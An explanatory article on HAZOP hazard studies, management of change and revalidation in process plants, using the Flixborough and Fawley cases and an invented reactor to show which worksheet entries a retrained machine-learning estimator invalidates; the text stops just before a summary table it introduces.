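# HAZOP studies and machine-learning models that change after deployment

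## What does a HAZOP study examine, and what does it take as fixed?

A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study is a method for finding out how an industrial system could go wrong. A team of engineers and operators goes through the design one piece at a time, asks how each piece could depart from what its designers intended, and records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The method comes from the chemical industry, and engineers have since applied it to offshore drilling, railway signalling and computer-controlled equipment.

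A completed HAZOP study describes a design as it stood when the team met. Chemical plants change afterwards, so their operators review each modification before making it (management of change) and periodically check the old study against the actual plant (revalidation). A machine-learning model installed in the plant can also change, sometimes without any event that the staff would recognise as a modification. Whether the study remains valid after such a change depends on what the team examined and what it assumed would stay fixed.

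### Origins at ICI

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was having trouble with its new, much larger plants in the early 1960s. In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity, and a later vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. In 1964 one of the company's divisions applied method study, a technique for questioning every step of a job, to the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry. ICI tried the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

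The wider industry heard of HAZOP in 1974, when ICI's H. G. Lawley published the first description and courses opened to outsiders. That year, an explosion at a British plant making an intermediate for nylon killed 28 people. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, credit the disaster with making HAZOP standard practice. They also date its invention to the 1970s, probably confusing it with the method's spread beyond ICI.

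Crawley notes that ICI's division wanted to examine the steady state of a large continuous plant, one that runs the same way hour after hour. For years, HAZOP teams had trouble with batch processes because they treated them as continuous.

### How a study proceeds

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, first issued an international standard for the method, numbered 61882, in 2001. The second edition is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which divides a study into four stages:

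1. Definition: a manager initiates the study, sets its scope and objectives, and assigns the roles.
2. Preparation: the study leader plans the sessions, collects data and documents, and settles the prompts that the team will use.
3. Examination: the team meets and works through the design.
4. Documentation and follow-up: the team records its findings, the responsible people sign them off, and someone tracks each action until it is closed.

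The team needs a leader, a recorder, the designers, the people who will run and maintain the plant, and specialists as required. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend five to eight people, including a chairperson independent of the operator and at least one member with the authority to approve expensive changes. The work is slow, and Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes. He advises the leader to stop when this happens, even if the discussion is half finished.

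Before the detailed questioning starts, someone divides the system into nodes. A node is one part of the system that the team examines separately: a length of pipe, a vessel, a step in a procedure, or a single signal in a control system. (The standard calls a node a "part", and it uses "control" for what plant engineers call a "safeguard".) Nodes tend to be small where the danger is high.

For each node the team states the design intent, which IEC defines as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour" for the properties that let the item do its job. For example, the intent might be to carry two tonnes of feed an hour at 20 °C from a tank to a reactor. Flow and temperature are parameters of that node. Other common parameters are pressure, level and concentration. The team then combines each parameter with a guide word, a short prompt that suggests a deviation from the intent.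 Combining LESS with flow gives "less flow", and the team asks what could cause it.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The intent fails completely | No flow |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Impurities in the feed |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Part of a fluid transfer |
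| REVERSE | Logical opposite | Backflow in a pipe |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong clock time | A step starts too late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong order | Heating before mixing |

Many pairings of a guide word with a parameter don't describe anything that could happen, so the leader normally picks out the meaningful ones in advance. In the meeting, the process designer explains a pipeline's purpose, operating conditions, instruments and protective systems. The team marks the pipeline on the drawing, takes the guide words in turn, notes any agreed changes in red, and highlights the whole line once it is done. At the end, the team reviews the whole drawing with a further set of prompts. The New South Wales Department of Planning stresses that the team should use the meeting to find problems and leave the difficult ones to be solved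 later.

The team records the study in a worksheet whose main columns are deviation, cause, consequence, safeguard and action. The header gives the design intent, the drawings examined, the team members and the date. Mocellin and colleagues advise the team to write the worst case in the consequence column, as if the protective equipment in the design were absent. Safeguards go in their own column so that a reader can see how much protection each one provides. A team may leave many deviations that need no action out of the report, but the New South Wales Department of Planning wants the safeguards recorded even then, so that nobody later removes one without knowing why it was there.

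### What the team takes as fixed

A HAZOP team treats four things as fixed during the study: the drawings, the operating envelope (the range of conditions in which the plant is meant to run), the behaviour of the components, and the independence of the safeguards.

The drawings come first because everything else depends on them. IEC makes an accurate and complete representation of the design a prerequisite for the examination, and for a process plant that usually means the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every vessel, line, valve and instrument. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), guidance from a body of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, tabulates the other documents that the 2016 standard requires. Among them are:

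- heat and material balances;
- the basis of operation;
- plot plans;
- the control narratives and interlock descriptions, which set out in words and tables what the control system does;
- data on how often the safety systems have had to act.

For a new plant, some of the operating evidence has to come from similar plants elsewhere. The same table marks several documents as not required, including change records, the previous HAZOP report, audit reports and changes in staffing. The IChemE Safety Centre says this is because the standard assumes a plant "as new". Nearly all the documents marked as not required record how a plant has moved away from its design.

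A HAZOP team can study only what the drawings show. *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a review by the consultancy Primatech, quotes the standard on this limit and on a partial remedy, a closing "common sense check" against a checklist. The team also does not verify the design intent. The leader should make sure that it is correct, but the checking is outside the study.

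The operating envelope includes feed rates, feed composition, weather, the number of people near the equipment, and how often the safety devices have to act. The IChemE Safety Centre gives the example of a device that the study assumed would operate at most once a year but that in practice operates every month. The drawing would still be right, but the judgement that the device was sufficient would no longer be supported.

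A HAZOP study assumes that each valve, pump or transmitter has a specified function and familiar ways to fail. When someone in the meeting asks what could cause more flow, the team answers from experience of how control valves stick and transmitters drift. The IEC asks the team to consider corrosion, decay and other deterioration, but the study still assumes that the specification from which a component deteriorates is stable. This assumption already fits programmable control systems less well, because they fail differently from pipes and pumps. The New South Wales Department of Planning therefore suggests a separate computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, for complex control systems, and counts poorly considered software modifications among the sources of danger.

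Independence means that one fault should not disable two safeguards, or both cause a deviation and disable the safeguard against it. In the New South Wales Department of Planning's example, a single failed input/output card can disable several control and information channels. The usual solutions are two separate systems or direct wiring for the key circuits.

These assumptions can fail together. Crawley describes two water tanks on an offshore platform. The flow into one had roughly doubled over five years and its level control was unreliable, so staff began to rely on the overflow pipe, which was meant as protection, to control the level. During an upset, water from the overloaded overflow got into the tanks' shared vent, and a tank collapsed under vacuum. The drawings showed the vent line and its slope, but Crawley doubts that an ordinary HAZOP would have found the problem.

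### Components that learn

A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To build one, engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program then changes the weights step by step so that the formula's outputs come closer to the known answers in a set of examples. The finished weights, together with the code that prepares inputs and handles outputs, make up one version of the model.

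An engineer can read a conventional interlock and see that it closes a valve above a certain temperature. Reading the weights of a sizeable model gives no comparable understanding, so people learn what it does mainly by testing it. Two versions that look the same on a piping and instrumentation diagram, with the same input and output variables, can have the same average error and still give different outputs in a particular situation.

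One version of a model can replace another in four ways. Retraining means training again, usually on newer data, and the result may share no weights with the old version. In fine-tuning, engineers start from the existing weights and continue training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Both normally follow from a decision by the plant or its contractor, which can trigger a change procedure. In a supplier update, the company that provides the model replaces it or alters the software around it, and the plant may not hear of it. In continual learning, the model adjusts its weights by small amounts from operating data while in service. Once someone has switched it on, no further decision or particular day marks the change.

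### An invented example: the reactor and its estimator

The plant described here does not exist, and all its numbers are invented.

A cooled, stirred reactor runs continuously at 90 °C. A liquid feed reacts in it and gives off heat. Some of the feed is always unreacted, and the design intent is to keep that portion at 4% of the reactor's contents by mass. No instrument measures this percentage directly, so a learned estimator computes it every minute from temperatures, flows and the heat the cooling water removes. Engineers trained the estimator on two years of plant records paired with laboratory results. The controller increases the feed when the estimate falls below 4% and reduces it when the estimate rises above 4%.

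If all the unreacted feed reacted at once with no cooling, each percentage point of it would heat the contents by 12 °C. At 4%, the temperature would rise by 48 °C, from 90 °C to 138 °C, which the vessel can withstand. Above 170 °C, the contents decompose and give off gas faster than the relief system can vent it. Reaching that temperature would take (170 − 90) / 12, or about 6.7%, unreacted feed.

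The node is the signal from the estimator to the controller. The guide word LESS, applied to the estimate, gives this row:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | LESS: estimate of unreacted feed is below the true value |
| Cause | Cooling-water flow meter reads high, so the reaction appears more complete than it is; or the plant runs in conditions absent from the training data |
| Consequence | Controller adds feed that the reactor does not need; unreacted feed accumulates; if it then reacts faster than the cooling can remove the heat, possible runaway, decomposition and rupture of the vessel |
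| Safeguards | (1) Independent high-temperature trip at 110 °C, which shuts the feed valve and starts emergency cooling. (2) Laboratory sample every four hours; operators stop the feed if unreacted feed exceeds 5% |
| Action | Operations manager to confirm that laboratory results reach the control room within 30 minutes |

The danger in this row comes from the feedback. If the estimate is always two points too low, a controller that works correctly will hold the true value at 6% while the control room display shows 4%. The opposite deviation, MORE, starves the reactor and reduces production, so it is more an operability problem than a safety problem.

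The four-hour interval is based on how fast unreacted feed can build up, which is at most 0.3 percentage points an hour with the feed valve wide open. In the worst case, one sample comes back just under 5%, the operators leave the feed on, and the next result arrives four and a half hours after the first sample was due. By then the reactor holds about 6.35%, a third of a point below 6.7%. The team can accept that margin, provided the valve is the size on the drawing and the reaction runs at the speed in the design documents.

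The trip has its own temperature sensor and its own wiring to the feed valve. If it shared a transmitter with the estimator, one fault could both corrupt the estimate and disable the trip. The laboratory sample is less independent than it looks, because the estimator was trained on the same laboratory's results. If the laboratory's analyser had read low throughout those two years, the estimates would include that error, and the samples would agree with them if the analyser still read low.

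The cause column depends on one version of the estimator. "Conditions absent from the training data" means absent from those two years of records, and the team's sense of how wrong the estimate could be comes from tests of that version. The worksheet has no column for a version number, so if the plant retrained the estimator next spring, the row would not change.

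## How do process plants keep a HAZOP valid when the plant changes?

Changes to ordinary equipment can make a HAZOP out of date, just as retraining the estimator can. If a fitter puts a larger feed valve on the reactor, the HAZOP worksheet doesn't change, even though the four-hour sampling interval depended on the old valve. Plants deal with this through management of change and revalidation. The 1974 accident that spread HAZOP through the chemical industry also showed the danger of leaving a modification unreviewed.

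### The Flixborough explosion

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, made an ingredient of nylon by reacting air with cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. *Temporary Reactor Bypass Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2023) describes a chain of six connected reactors. The day after staff found a leaking crack in the fifth, managers met and decided to remove that reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, before they knew what had caused the crack.

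Jenson, Lawford and colleagues report in *Safety under scrutiny* that staff at Flixborough made no engineering drawings or calculations for the pipe, and that the acting chief mechanical engineer, who signed it off, lacked the qualifications for his post. According to an account in Chemistry World, someone sketched the layout in chalk on the workshop floor. A few scaffold poles supported the pipe. Nobody pressure-tested the finished pipework, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The pipe held for a few weeks. On 1 June 1974, while operators were restarting the plant after a shutdown, it failed and released tonnes of boiling cyclohexane, which exploded. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36.

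An earlier change had cracked the reactor. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* retells the official inquiry's finding that staff had dealt with a previous small leak by spraying cooling water over the outside of the vessel. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which crack steel that is under stress. Mundy, a chemical engineer, isn't certain that a change review would have caught this. The reviewers would have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the steel could corrode. Somebody would also have had to recognize that hosing down a vessel was a change, which is much less obvious than when a reactor is removed.

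Temporary pipes continued to cause accidents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) described another failure in which staff had altered the piping without a change review and had supported it badly.

### Management of change

In the United States, plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). It requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect the process. Some staffing changes count too. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 memorandum in which the regulator explained when staffing changes need a review.

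Before any change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures that need altering, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. Suppose that the operators of the invented reactor want more production, and ask for a feed valve that passes half as much again when fully open. Combining the US rule with the practices that Mundy recommends, the request would go through these steps:

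1. Request: an engineer describes the change, marks it on the drawings and attaches the calculations. A temporary change gets an end date.
2. Technical basis: the engineer explains why the plant needs the valve and what the alternatives are. Mundy counts settling on one solution before studying the problem as a common mistake, and the Flixborough managers made it.
3. Hazard review: a team with enough independence from the proposer works out what the change could do. For a complex change to the process, the team may hold a small HAZOP.
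4. Authorisation: a manager approves or rejects the change. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the manager.
5. Documents: staff update the drawings, the safety information and the operating procedures.
6. Training: the employer informs and trains the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects, before the plant restarts.

If the modification is big enough to alter the plant's safety information, the employer must also hold a pre-startup safety review to check that the construction matches the design, the procedures are adequate and the training is complete.

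The reviewers return to the reactor's old HAZOP at step 3. Suppose the new valve raises the fastest build-up of unreacted feed from 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points an hour. In the HAZOP team's worst case, with four and a half hours between results, the level could climb from just under 5% to about 7.0%, past the 6.7% at which the contents can decompose. The reviewers could still approve the valve if the laboratory took a sample every two hours, which would lower the worst case to about 6.1%. Their approval would then depend on a change to the laboratory's rota, which the plant drawings would not show.

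Under the US rule, the employer must update the safety information and operating procedures after a change, but the paragraph on management of change doesn't require amending the hazard analysis itself. An employer can therefore comply while the old HAZOP still lists a four-hour interval and a separate change file lists two hours, until the next revalidation reconciles them.

Some changes can't wait for the full procedure. If a plant runs short of something overnight, as Flixborough ran short of nitrogen during its last start-up, the staff on shift have to decide what to do without most of the engineers. Mundy describes companies that allow a shorter emergency review, followed by a full one at the first opportunity. He warns that the shorter review must keep the core of the normal procedure and needs someone competent on site at all hours.

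### Replacement in kind

The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind" from management of change, and defines it as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Without such an exemption, a plant would have to review every new gasket and bearing.

The exemption for replacements in kind is safe only if the specification lists the properties the HAZOP relied on. Suppose the reactor's feed valve wears out and the storeroom supplies one from another manufacturer, with the same pipe size, pressure rating and materials. If the specification lists only those properties, the new valve is a replacement in kind even if it passes 50% more flow. If the specification also sets a maximum flow that the new valve exceeds, the valve is not a replacement in kind and needs a review. The HAZOP team relied on the maximum flow when it accepted the sampling interval, but whoever wrote the specification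 may never have seen the HAZOP. Whether a retrained model counts as a replacement in kind also depends on what the specification lists.

### Revalidation every five years

The employer must have a qualified team update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years after the initial analysis, so that it matches the current process. The team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the analysis method. HAZOP is one of several methods that the rule accepts. The employer must keep every analysis and revalidation for the life of the process.

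The rule sets no method for revalidation, so a team can start a new study or revise parts of the old one. *The Study of HAZOP Revalidation Approach* (2017), a conference abstract, stated that no systematic approach existed to guide the work, and described the purpose as finding how the risk had changed cumulatively over the years. Change files are poorly suited to showing cumulative change because each records one decision.

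### Creeping change

Creeping change is gradual change that no single decision caused. Management of change misses it because the procedure starts with a request, and nobody submits one for a change that nobody decided to make. Sometimes people did make a decision, such as lengthening a maintenance interval or accepting a slightly different feedstock, but regarded it as routine.

The reactor could lose its safety margin this way without anyone touching the equipment. Suppose the laboratory takes on work for another unit, and over three years the delay between taking a sample and getting its result to the control room grows from half an hour to two hours. The delay grows only slightly each month, and the drawings and worksheet stay the same. But in the worst case, the operators now wait six hours between one sample and the result of the next, and unreacted feed can build up to 6.8%.

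*HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes a tank explosion that killed one person and injured 36. Several small departures from the tank's original design and operation had together raised the temperature of the material entering it, and a heat-producing reaction then overpressurised the tank.

### The Delta HAZOP

Kenny worked at ExxonMobil's refinery and petrochemical site at Fawley, in southern England, where the company tried a revalidation method aimed at creeping change. ExxonMobil offered the method to the IChemE Safety Centre, which published guidance on it in 2021 and a second revision in November 2024. In a Delta HAZOP, the team examines what has changed since the last study instead of reviewing the whole design again.

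The IChemE Safety Centre says that the method, despite its name, is not a HAZOP as the IEC standard defines one. The team uses a checklist of possible changes instead of guide words. If a drawing has changed, the team reviews the altered lines one by one, as a HAZOP team would.

A Delta HAZOP reuses most of the previous study without rechecking it, so the previous study has to be good. The IChemE Safety Centre asks for at least one study from the design stage and one high-quality HAZOP of the plant in operation. Kenny asks for two previous HAZOPs, the second with markedly fewer and less serious findings than the first. That drop is some evidence that most of the hazards have been found, which a single operating study can't provide. Both want the earlier findings resolved and a working management of change procedure. The IChemE Safety Centre also rules the method out where the earlier HAZOP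 was largely copied from an "identical" unit, because units develop differences once they are in operation.

The preparation takes longer than for an ordinary HAZOP, since someone has to collect and analyse years of records:

| Records | What the team looks for |
|---|---|
| Feed rates, compositions, temperatures and other process trends | Operation outside the range that the old study assumed |
| Demands on safety systems | Alarms and trips that act more often than the old study assumed |
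| Management of change files | Combined effects, temporary changes left open too long, changes that bypassed the procedure |
| Maintenance and test records | Longer test intervals, early failures |
| Incidents and near misses | Causes that the old study left out or judged unlikely |
| Staffing, nearby buildings, weather | People and conditions that no longer match the old assumptions |

The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a complete new HAZOP instead in some circumstances, such as new chemicals, equipment that has changed the plant's operating range, a larger population nearby, unresolved high-risk findings, or drawings that no longer match the plant. A significant incident or near miss since the last study is another reason for a new HAZOP, because it may have exposed a weakness in the old one. A change of owner can also be a reason, if the new company tolerates less risk. The guidance has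 no scoring system for these factors and leaves the choice to engineering judgement.

Its worked example is an invented plant that doses drinking water with chlorine. Ten years after the last HAZOP, a specialist checks the conditions and finds few logged changes, good records and no new chemicals. But the near-miss reports show that automatic shutdowns have risen from one a year to about five. Operators restarted the plant successfully each time, so nobody finished investigating. The team notices that low-water-flow alarms occur at about the same times as the shutdowns. Operators had suspected the flow switches, but the instrument engineer confirms that the switches read correctly. The team finds that, seven years earlier, someone had extended the maintenance interval for the pumps' motor control equipment from one year to four without a change review. It concludes that the motors are probably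 losing power intermittently, raises its rating of the likelihood of pump failure, and recommends more frequent maintenance.

The example also shows a weakness in the conditions. Before the workshop, the plant's lead engineer had confirmed that staff put changes through the procedure, and spot checks had found the change files well documented. But checking files can't reveal a change for which nobody opened one. The team caught this change because it had raised a number that the plant happened to record. If the pumps had kept running while some unmeasured part wore out, both the earlier checks and the workshop could have missed the change.

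### What repeated studies find

ExxonMobil developed the method because its repeated HAZOPs were finding less and less. Kenny reports that the risk teams discovered on several refinery units, measured on a relative scale, fell steeply as they repeated the studies. Chemical Industry Digest, a trade publication, reports that on ExxonMobil's refinery units the second HAZOP found 15–20% as many risks as the first, and the fourth found 5–15% as many as the second. At those rates, if the first study found 100 risks, the fourth would have found at most three.

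Kenny takes this as a success, reasoning that the early studies found the serious hazards and the company dealt with them. Chemical Industry Digest suggests another explanation, that a team with the old report in front of it is biased by it and may treat the exercise as a formality. The counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because the list would be short whether the unit had no hazards left to find or the team had stopped looking.

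A case from Fawley suggests that repeated HAZOPs were missing something. The unit had towers whose relief valves discharged into the open air, similar to the tower that operators overfilled at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, causing an explosion. ExxonMobil had assessed the risk of overfilling as low, relying on a high-level alarm. The Delta HAZOP team checked the alarm records and found that the worst alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment, a sharp rise on earlier years.

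The cause was outside the unit. When steam ran short, the site cut off steam to this unit to protect more critical users, so the unit now shut down unexpectedly two or three times a year and had to be restarted. During a typical restart, the liquid level rose above its operating range. A site visit showed that the alarm was connected so low on the tower that it could sound while the level was within its normal control range, and operators might get used to it. The alarm was also tested only once every three or four years, down from several times a year.

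The extra restarts made overfilling about ten times as likely as the old assessment had assumed, and the team decided it couldn't count on operators responding to the alarm during start-up. That raised the risk from low to medium. The unit had eight similar towers, so the study produced eight new medium risks. The previous HAZOP had already identified the hazard, and going through the guide words again would probably have produced the same entry, but the frequency behind that entry had changed.

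Kenny found that most of the new risks came from subtle changes like these, while his teams' reviews of formal change files found little. He takes this to mean that plants with a mature procedure manage known changes well. The first two Delta HAZOPs at Fawley produced about half the comments he would have expected from ordinary HAZOPs but identified more of the significant risks. The method also halved the review time.

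This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from two studies at one site, reported by the company that invented the method. Kenny compared the results with those from similar units, so nobody knows what an ordinary HAZOP of the same units would have found. He acknowledges that a Delta HAZOP misses whatever the previous team missed, and suggests alternating it with complete studies, which takes less staff time than a complete study in every cycle. The IChemE Safety Centre allows consecutive Delta HAZOPs if the plant meets the conditions each time.

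Finding a gradual change helps only if someone acts on it. In November 2022, part of a steel tower at Fawley refinery collapsed, and about 2,400 kg of liquefied petroleum gas escaped. *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery*, an announcement by the regulator HSE, reports that the company had failed to deal with long-standing corrosion. That finding concerns the tower's upkeep and isn't evidence for or against the Delta HAZOP.

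### What these procedures depend on

Someone has to notice a change before anyone can review it. Even the Delta HAZOP relies partly on memory. In the chlorine example, the specialist asks for an operator with at least ten years' experience, who can recall how the plant used to run. The plant's incident reports covered only five of the ten years because the company had switched recording systems.

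The change must also have a boundary, so that reviewers know where to look for its effects. The chlorine plant had replaced a 5 mm strainer mesh with a 15 mm one to stop blockages. A coarser mesh lets larger particles through to the pumps, so the team knew to check the pumps for damage, and found none. Reviewers can follow pipes and wires from the altered part to whatever it could affect. But at Flixborough, the additive reached the steel through a hose that no one had listed as a connection.

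Changes must be rare enough for people to review them one at a time. AIChE (2013) estimates that a typical process hazard analysis takes about a week. Reviewing a single change takes much less time but still needs several specialists, and Mundy warns that people may try to bypass a procedure that is too slow. Large sites may employ someone full-time to administer the procedure. In the chlorine example, the plant had made one permanent change in ten years, along with two temporary ones that were still open. A plant that retrained a model every month would make 120 changes in the same period.

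## Which parts of a completed study does a model update invalidate?

Suppose the invented plant retrains its estimator next spring. An engineer runs the original training program on most of the last twelve months of plant records and laboratory results, then tests the new version on the rest. The specification's only requirement for the estimator is an average error of no more than 2.0% of its range. The range is 0 to 20% unreacted feed, so the limit is 0.4 percentage points. The old version only just met it, with an average error of 2.0%. The new version's average error is 1.5%, and the engineer installs it the same afternoon without filing a change request.

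### Does retraining count as a change?

The engineer may not have broken the US rule as written. The new version satisfies the only specification, so it could count as a replacement in kind, and nobody would need to reopen the HAZOP.

The insurer guideline *Replacement in Kind* (AXA XL Risk Consulting, 2020) gives this reading some support. It counts moving an identical control format to equivalent computer hardware as a replacement in kind, which needs no review, but switching an advanced control strategy on or off as a change. Retraining falls between these examples because the strategy keeps running in the same format but computes its outputs differently.

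As with the worn-out feed valve, however, the specification may omit a property that the HAZOP relied on, and AXA XL Risk Consulting concedes that the judgement also requires knowledge of "unstated but related factors". For example, replacing a rising-stem valve with one that has no rising stem is a change if the procedure tells the operator to open it a set number of turns. The two valves could have the same pressure rating, and the number of turns is in the procedure rather than the specification.

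Plants do miss such properties. ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue* describes a plant that ruined a batch of product after its purchasing staff switched to a cheaper supplier. The new feed was twice as concentrated, but the change procedure didn't catch the difference because the plant was still buying "the same material". SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind* notes that US regulators defined "replacement in kind" but never defined "change", and questions the industry's habit of exempting a replacement valve from the change procedure whenever its materials, pressure rating and temperature rating match the original's.

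The estimator's specification has a gap of this sort because it sets no separate limit for start-up. The reactor restarts about seven times a year and takes about a day to settle each time, so start-up makes up about 2% of operating time. During start-up, the average error rose from 3% of range with the old version to 9% with the new one, which nearly always reads low. In steady running the error fell from 1.98% to 1.35%, so the overall average still fell. Start-ups would have to take up nearly a tenth of operating time before the overall average got worse.

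AIChE's glossary entry *Replacement-in-kind (RIK)* has a stricter definition, under which an alternative must not adversely affect the use of the item or associated items. The new estimator fails that condition, but the engineer could only have known this by testing start-up separately, and such a test is already part of a review. AXA XL Risk Consulting calls this a paradox because the exemption exists to avoid a review, yet someone has to review the item to be sure that it is exempt. Its solution is to keep a list of replacements that staff have already reviewed and exempt anything identical to them. This works for gaskets, but a retrained model is hardly ever identical to an earlier one.

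The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US science advisory body, treats the training examples as a learned component's functional specification, which engineers would write themselves for an ordinary component. If so, retraining on new data changes the specification, and the exemption can't apply. Retraining on the old data would satisfy the specification automatically, even if the new version behaved differently where examples were sparse. The report also considers such a specification always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

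A longer specification would solve only part of the problem. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and verifying the component in each one, with data that a separate team collected. The new version would have failed a 3% limit for start-up. But the plant can only write limits for situations that somebody thought of. The HAZOP team also relied on the source of the training data, which no accuracy test measures.

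*Sources Of Changes*, guidance on replacing equipment, sets a stricter test, under which fitting anything other than the identical part is a change, though engineers may define acceptable substitutes in advance. By this test, nearly every retraining is a change until someone defines acceptable substitutes for models. That seems the better reading for learned components. The US exemption only settles whether the plant must review the update when it happens. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) still requires the hazard analysis to cover the safety controls and "their interrelationships", but the plant might not check this until the next revalidation. If it retrains the model every spring, it could have gone through five versions by then.

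### The worksheet, column by column

An update doesn't invalidate the whole worksheet. How much of it survives depends on the column and on what the engineers did to the model. For the estimator, there are five cases:

- Same data and method: the engineers train again on the same records with the same program. Only the random starting weights differ.
- New data: they use the same program on newer records, as in the example.
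- Fine-tuning: they use a small dataset, such as last year's start-up samples.
- New architecture: they change the formula itself, for instance to one that uses the past hour of measurements instead of the current minute.
- New inputs or tools: they connect another sensor, or allow the model to do something new, such as change the reactor's temperature setting.

The deviations column mostly remains valid after a model update. The node is the signal from the estimator to the controller, and any version can send a value that is too low. A new input or tool adds a signal, which needs its own rows. The deviations missing from the old worksheet are a bigger problem, because the team left out those it thought needed no action, and that judgement depended on how the old version behaved. If the team dismissed LATE because the estimate came from the current minute's readings, that reasoning fails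 when a new version uses the past hour's readings. A faulty reading would then affect the estimate for an hour after the sensor recovered.

**Causes.** The old row lists a cooling-water flow meter that reads high as a cause because the old version relied on that meter. A new version might rely on it less and give more weight to the feed tank's temperature, which the team had no reason to discuss. Learned components can pick up such associations by accident. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Even retraining on the same data can shift weight from one sensor to another.

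The row's other cause, "conditions absent from the training data", has the same wording but now means something different. The original two years of data included the plant's commissioning, with about forty restarts, which at six samples a day gave about 240 start-up samples. The last twelve months gave 42, out of about 2,190 samples in all. The National Academies explain that training tends to reduce overall error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases to make fewer on common ones, so it's no surprise that the model got worse at start-up.

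Retraining on operating data creates another gap. Over the last twelve months the controller used the estimator to hold unreacted feed near 4%, so the records contain few examples of 6%, where a correct estimate matters most. Records from before the estimator went into service probably varied more. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter et al., Journal of System Safety, 2023) suggests a separate hazard analysis of the training dataset, which could find such gaps.

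**Likelihoods.** The reactor's worksheet has no column for these, but many teams rate how likely each row is. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how to calculate a rating for a learned component. They turn the HAZOP results into a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause an accident. From the tolerable accident rate, they work back to the failure probability each component may have. For a component that sorts inputs into classes, they define that probability as

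λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the probability density of meeting x in operation. Retraining can change I for any input. If the site restarts the reactor more often, as happened to the refinery unit at Fawley when steam ran short, Op changes even though the model is the same. Dong and colleagues designed the method for a model that has finished training, and expect engineers to retrain and reassess the model until it is reliable enough. The result therefore applies to one version of the model under one pattern of use.

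A similar calculation works for the estimator. Call an estimate dangerous if it is at least 2.7 percentage points too low, which would let the true level reach 6.7% while the display shows 4%. Suppose the old version gave a dangerous estimate at one restart in a hundred, and 0.03 times a year in steady running. With seven restarts a year, that is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1 dangerous estimates a year, or one every ten years. The new version has a lower average error, but it gives a dangerous estimate at one restart in seven and 0.02 times a year in steady running, or about one a year in total. If the laboratory check misses one dangerous estimate in ten and the temperature trip fails one time in a hundred, the expected frequency of a runaway has risen from once in 10,000 years to about once in 1,000.

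**Consequences** mostly remain valid after a model update, because the plant determines them. Retraining doesn't change how much heat the unreacted feed can give off or when the contents decompose. The team also recorded the worst case, so the entry doesn't depend on how good the estimator is.

A new version that can change the reactor's temperature setting can cause accidents that the old one couldn't. An update can also lead people to run the plant differently. A manager who sees the lower average error might raise the target from 4% to 4.5% unreacted feed to get more production. The temperature after a complete reaction would then be 144 °C instead of 138 °C, and an average start-up error of 1.8 points would take the true level of unreacted feed to 6.3%.

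**Safeguards.** The temperature trip remains a valid safeguard after retraining on any data. An update that gave the model the trip's sensor as an extra input would invalidate it, because the trip would no longer be independent of the model. A new architecture might need a different computer, and someone would have to check that no safeguard shares it.

The update weakens the laboratory check even more, because the engineer has now trained the estimator on the samples that were meant to verify it. The old version had learned only from results obtained before it went into service. If the laboratory analyser later began to read one point low, the control room would see 4% on the display and 3% from the laboratory, and someone would probably investigate. After retraining on a year of those low results, the estimator also reads one point low, so the display and the laboratory both show 4% when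 the true level is 5%.

This analyser error uses up the safety margin. When the laboratory reports just under 5%, the true level is just under 6%, and in the team's worst case it can rise another 1.35 points before the next result arrives. That would take it above 7.3%, past the 6.7% limit. An analyser error of a third of a point would remove the margin. The one-in-ten figure for missed estimates no longer applies to this fault either, because the fault both causes the bad estimate and hides it.

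To restore the safeguard, the plant would need a second analyser with separate calibration, or regular checks against reference samples of known composition. Keeping some samples out of the training data wouldn't restore it, because those samples come from the same analyser.

**Actions.** An action such as getting laboratory results to the control room within 30 minutes stays valid after an update. If the team had asked an engineer to test how the estimator responds to a faulty flow meter, the result would apply only to the version tested.

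The table gives the result for each kind of update. "Stand" means that the team can keep the old entries.

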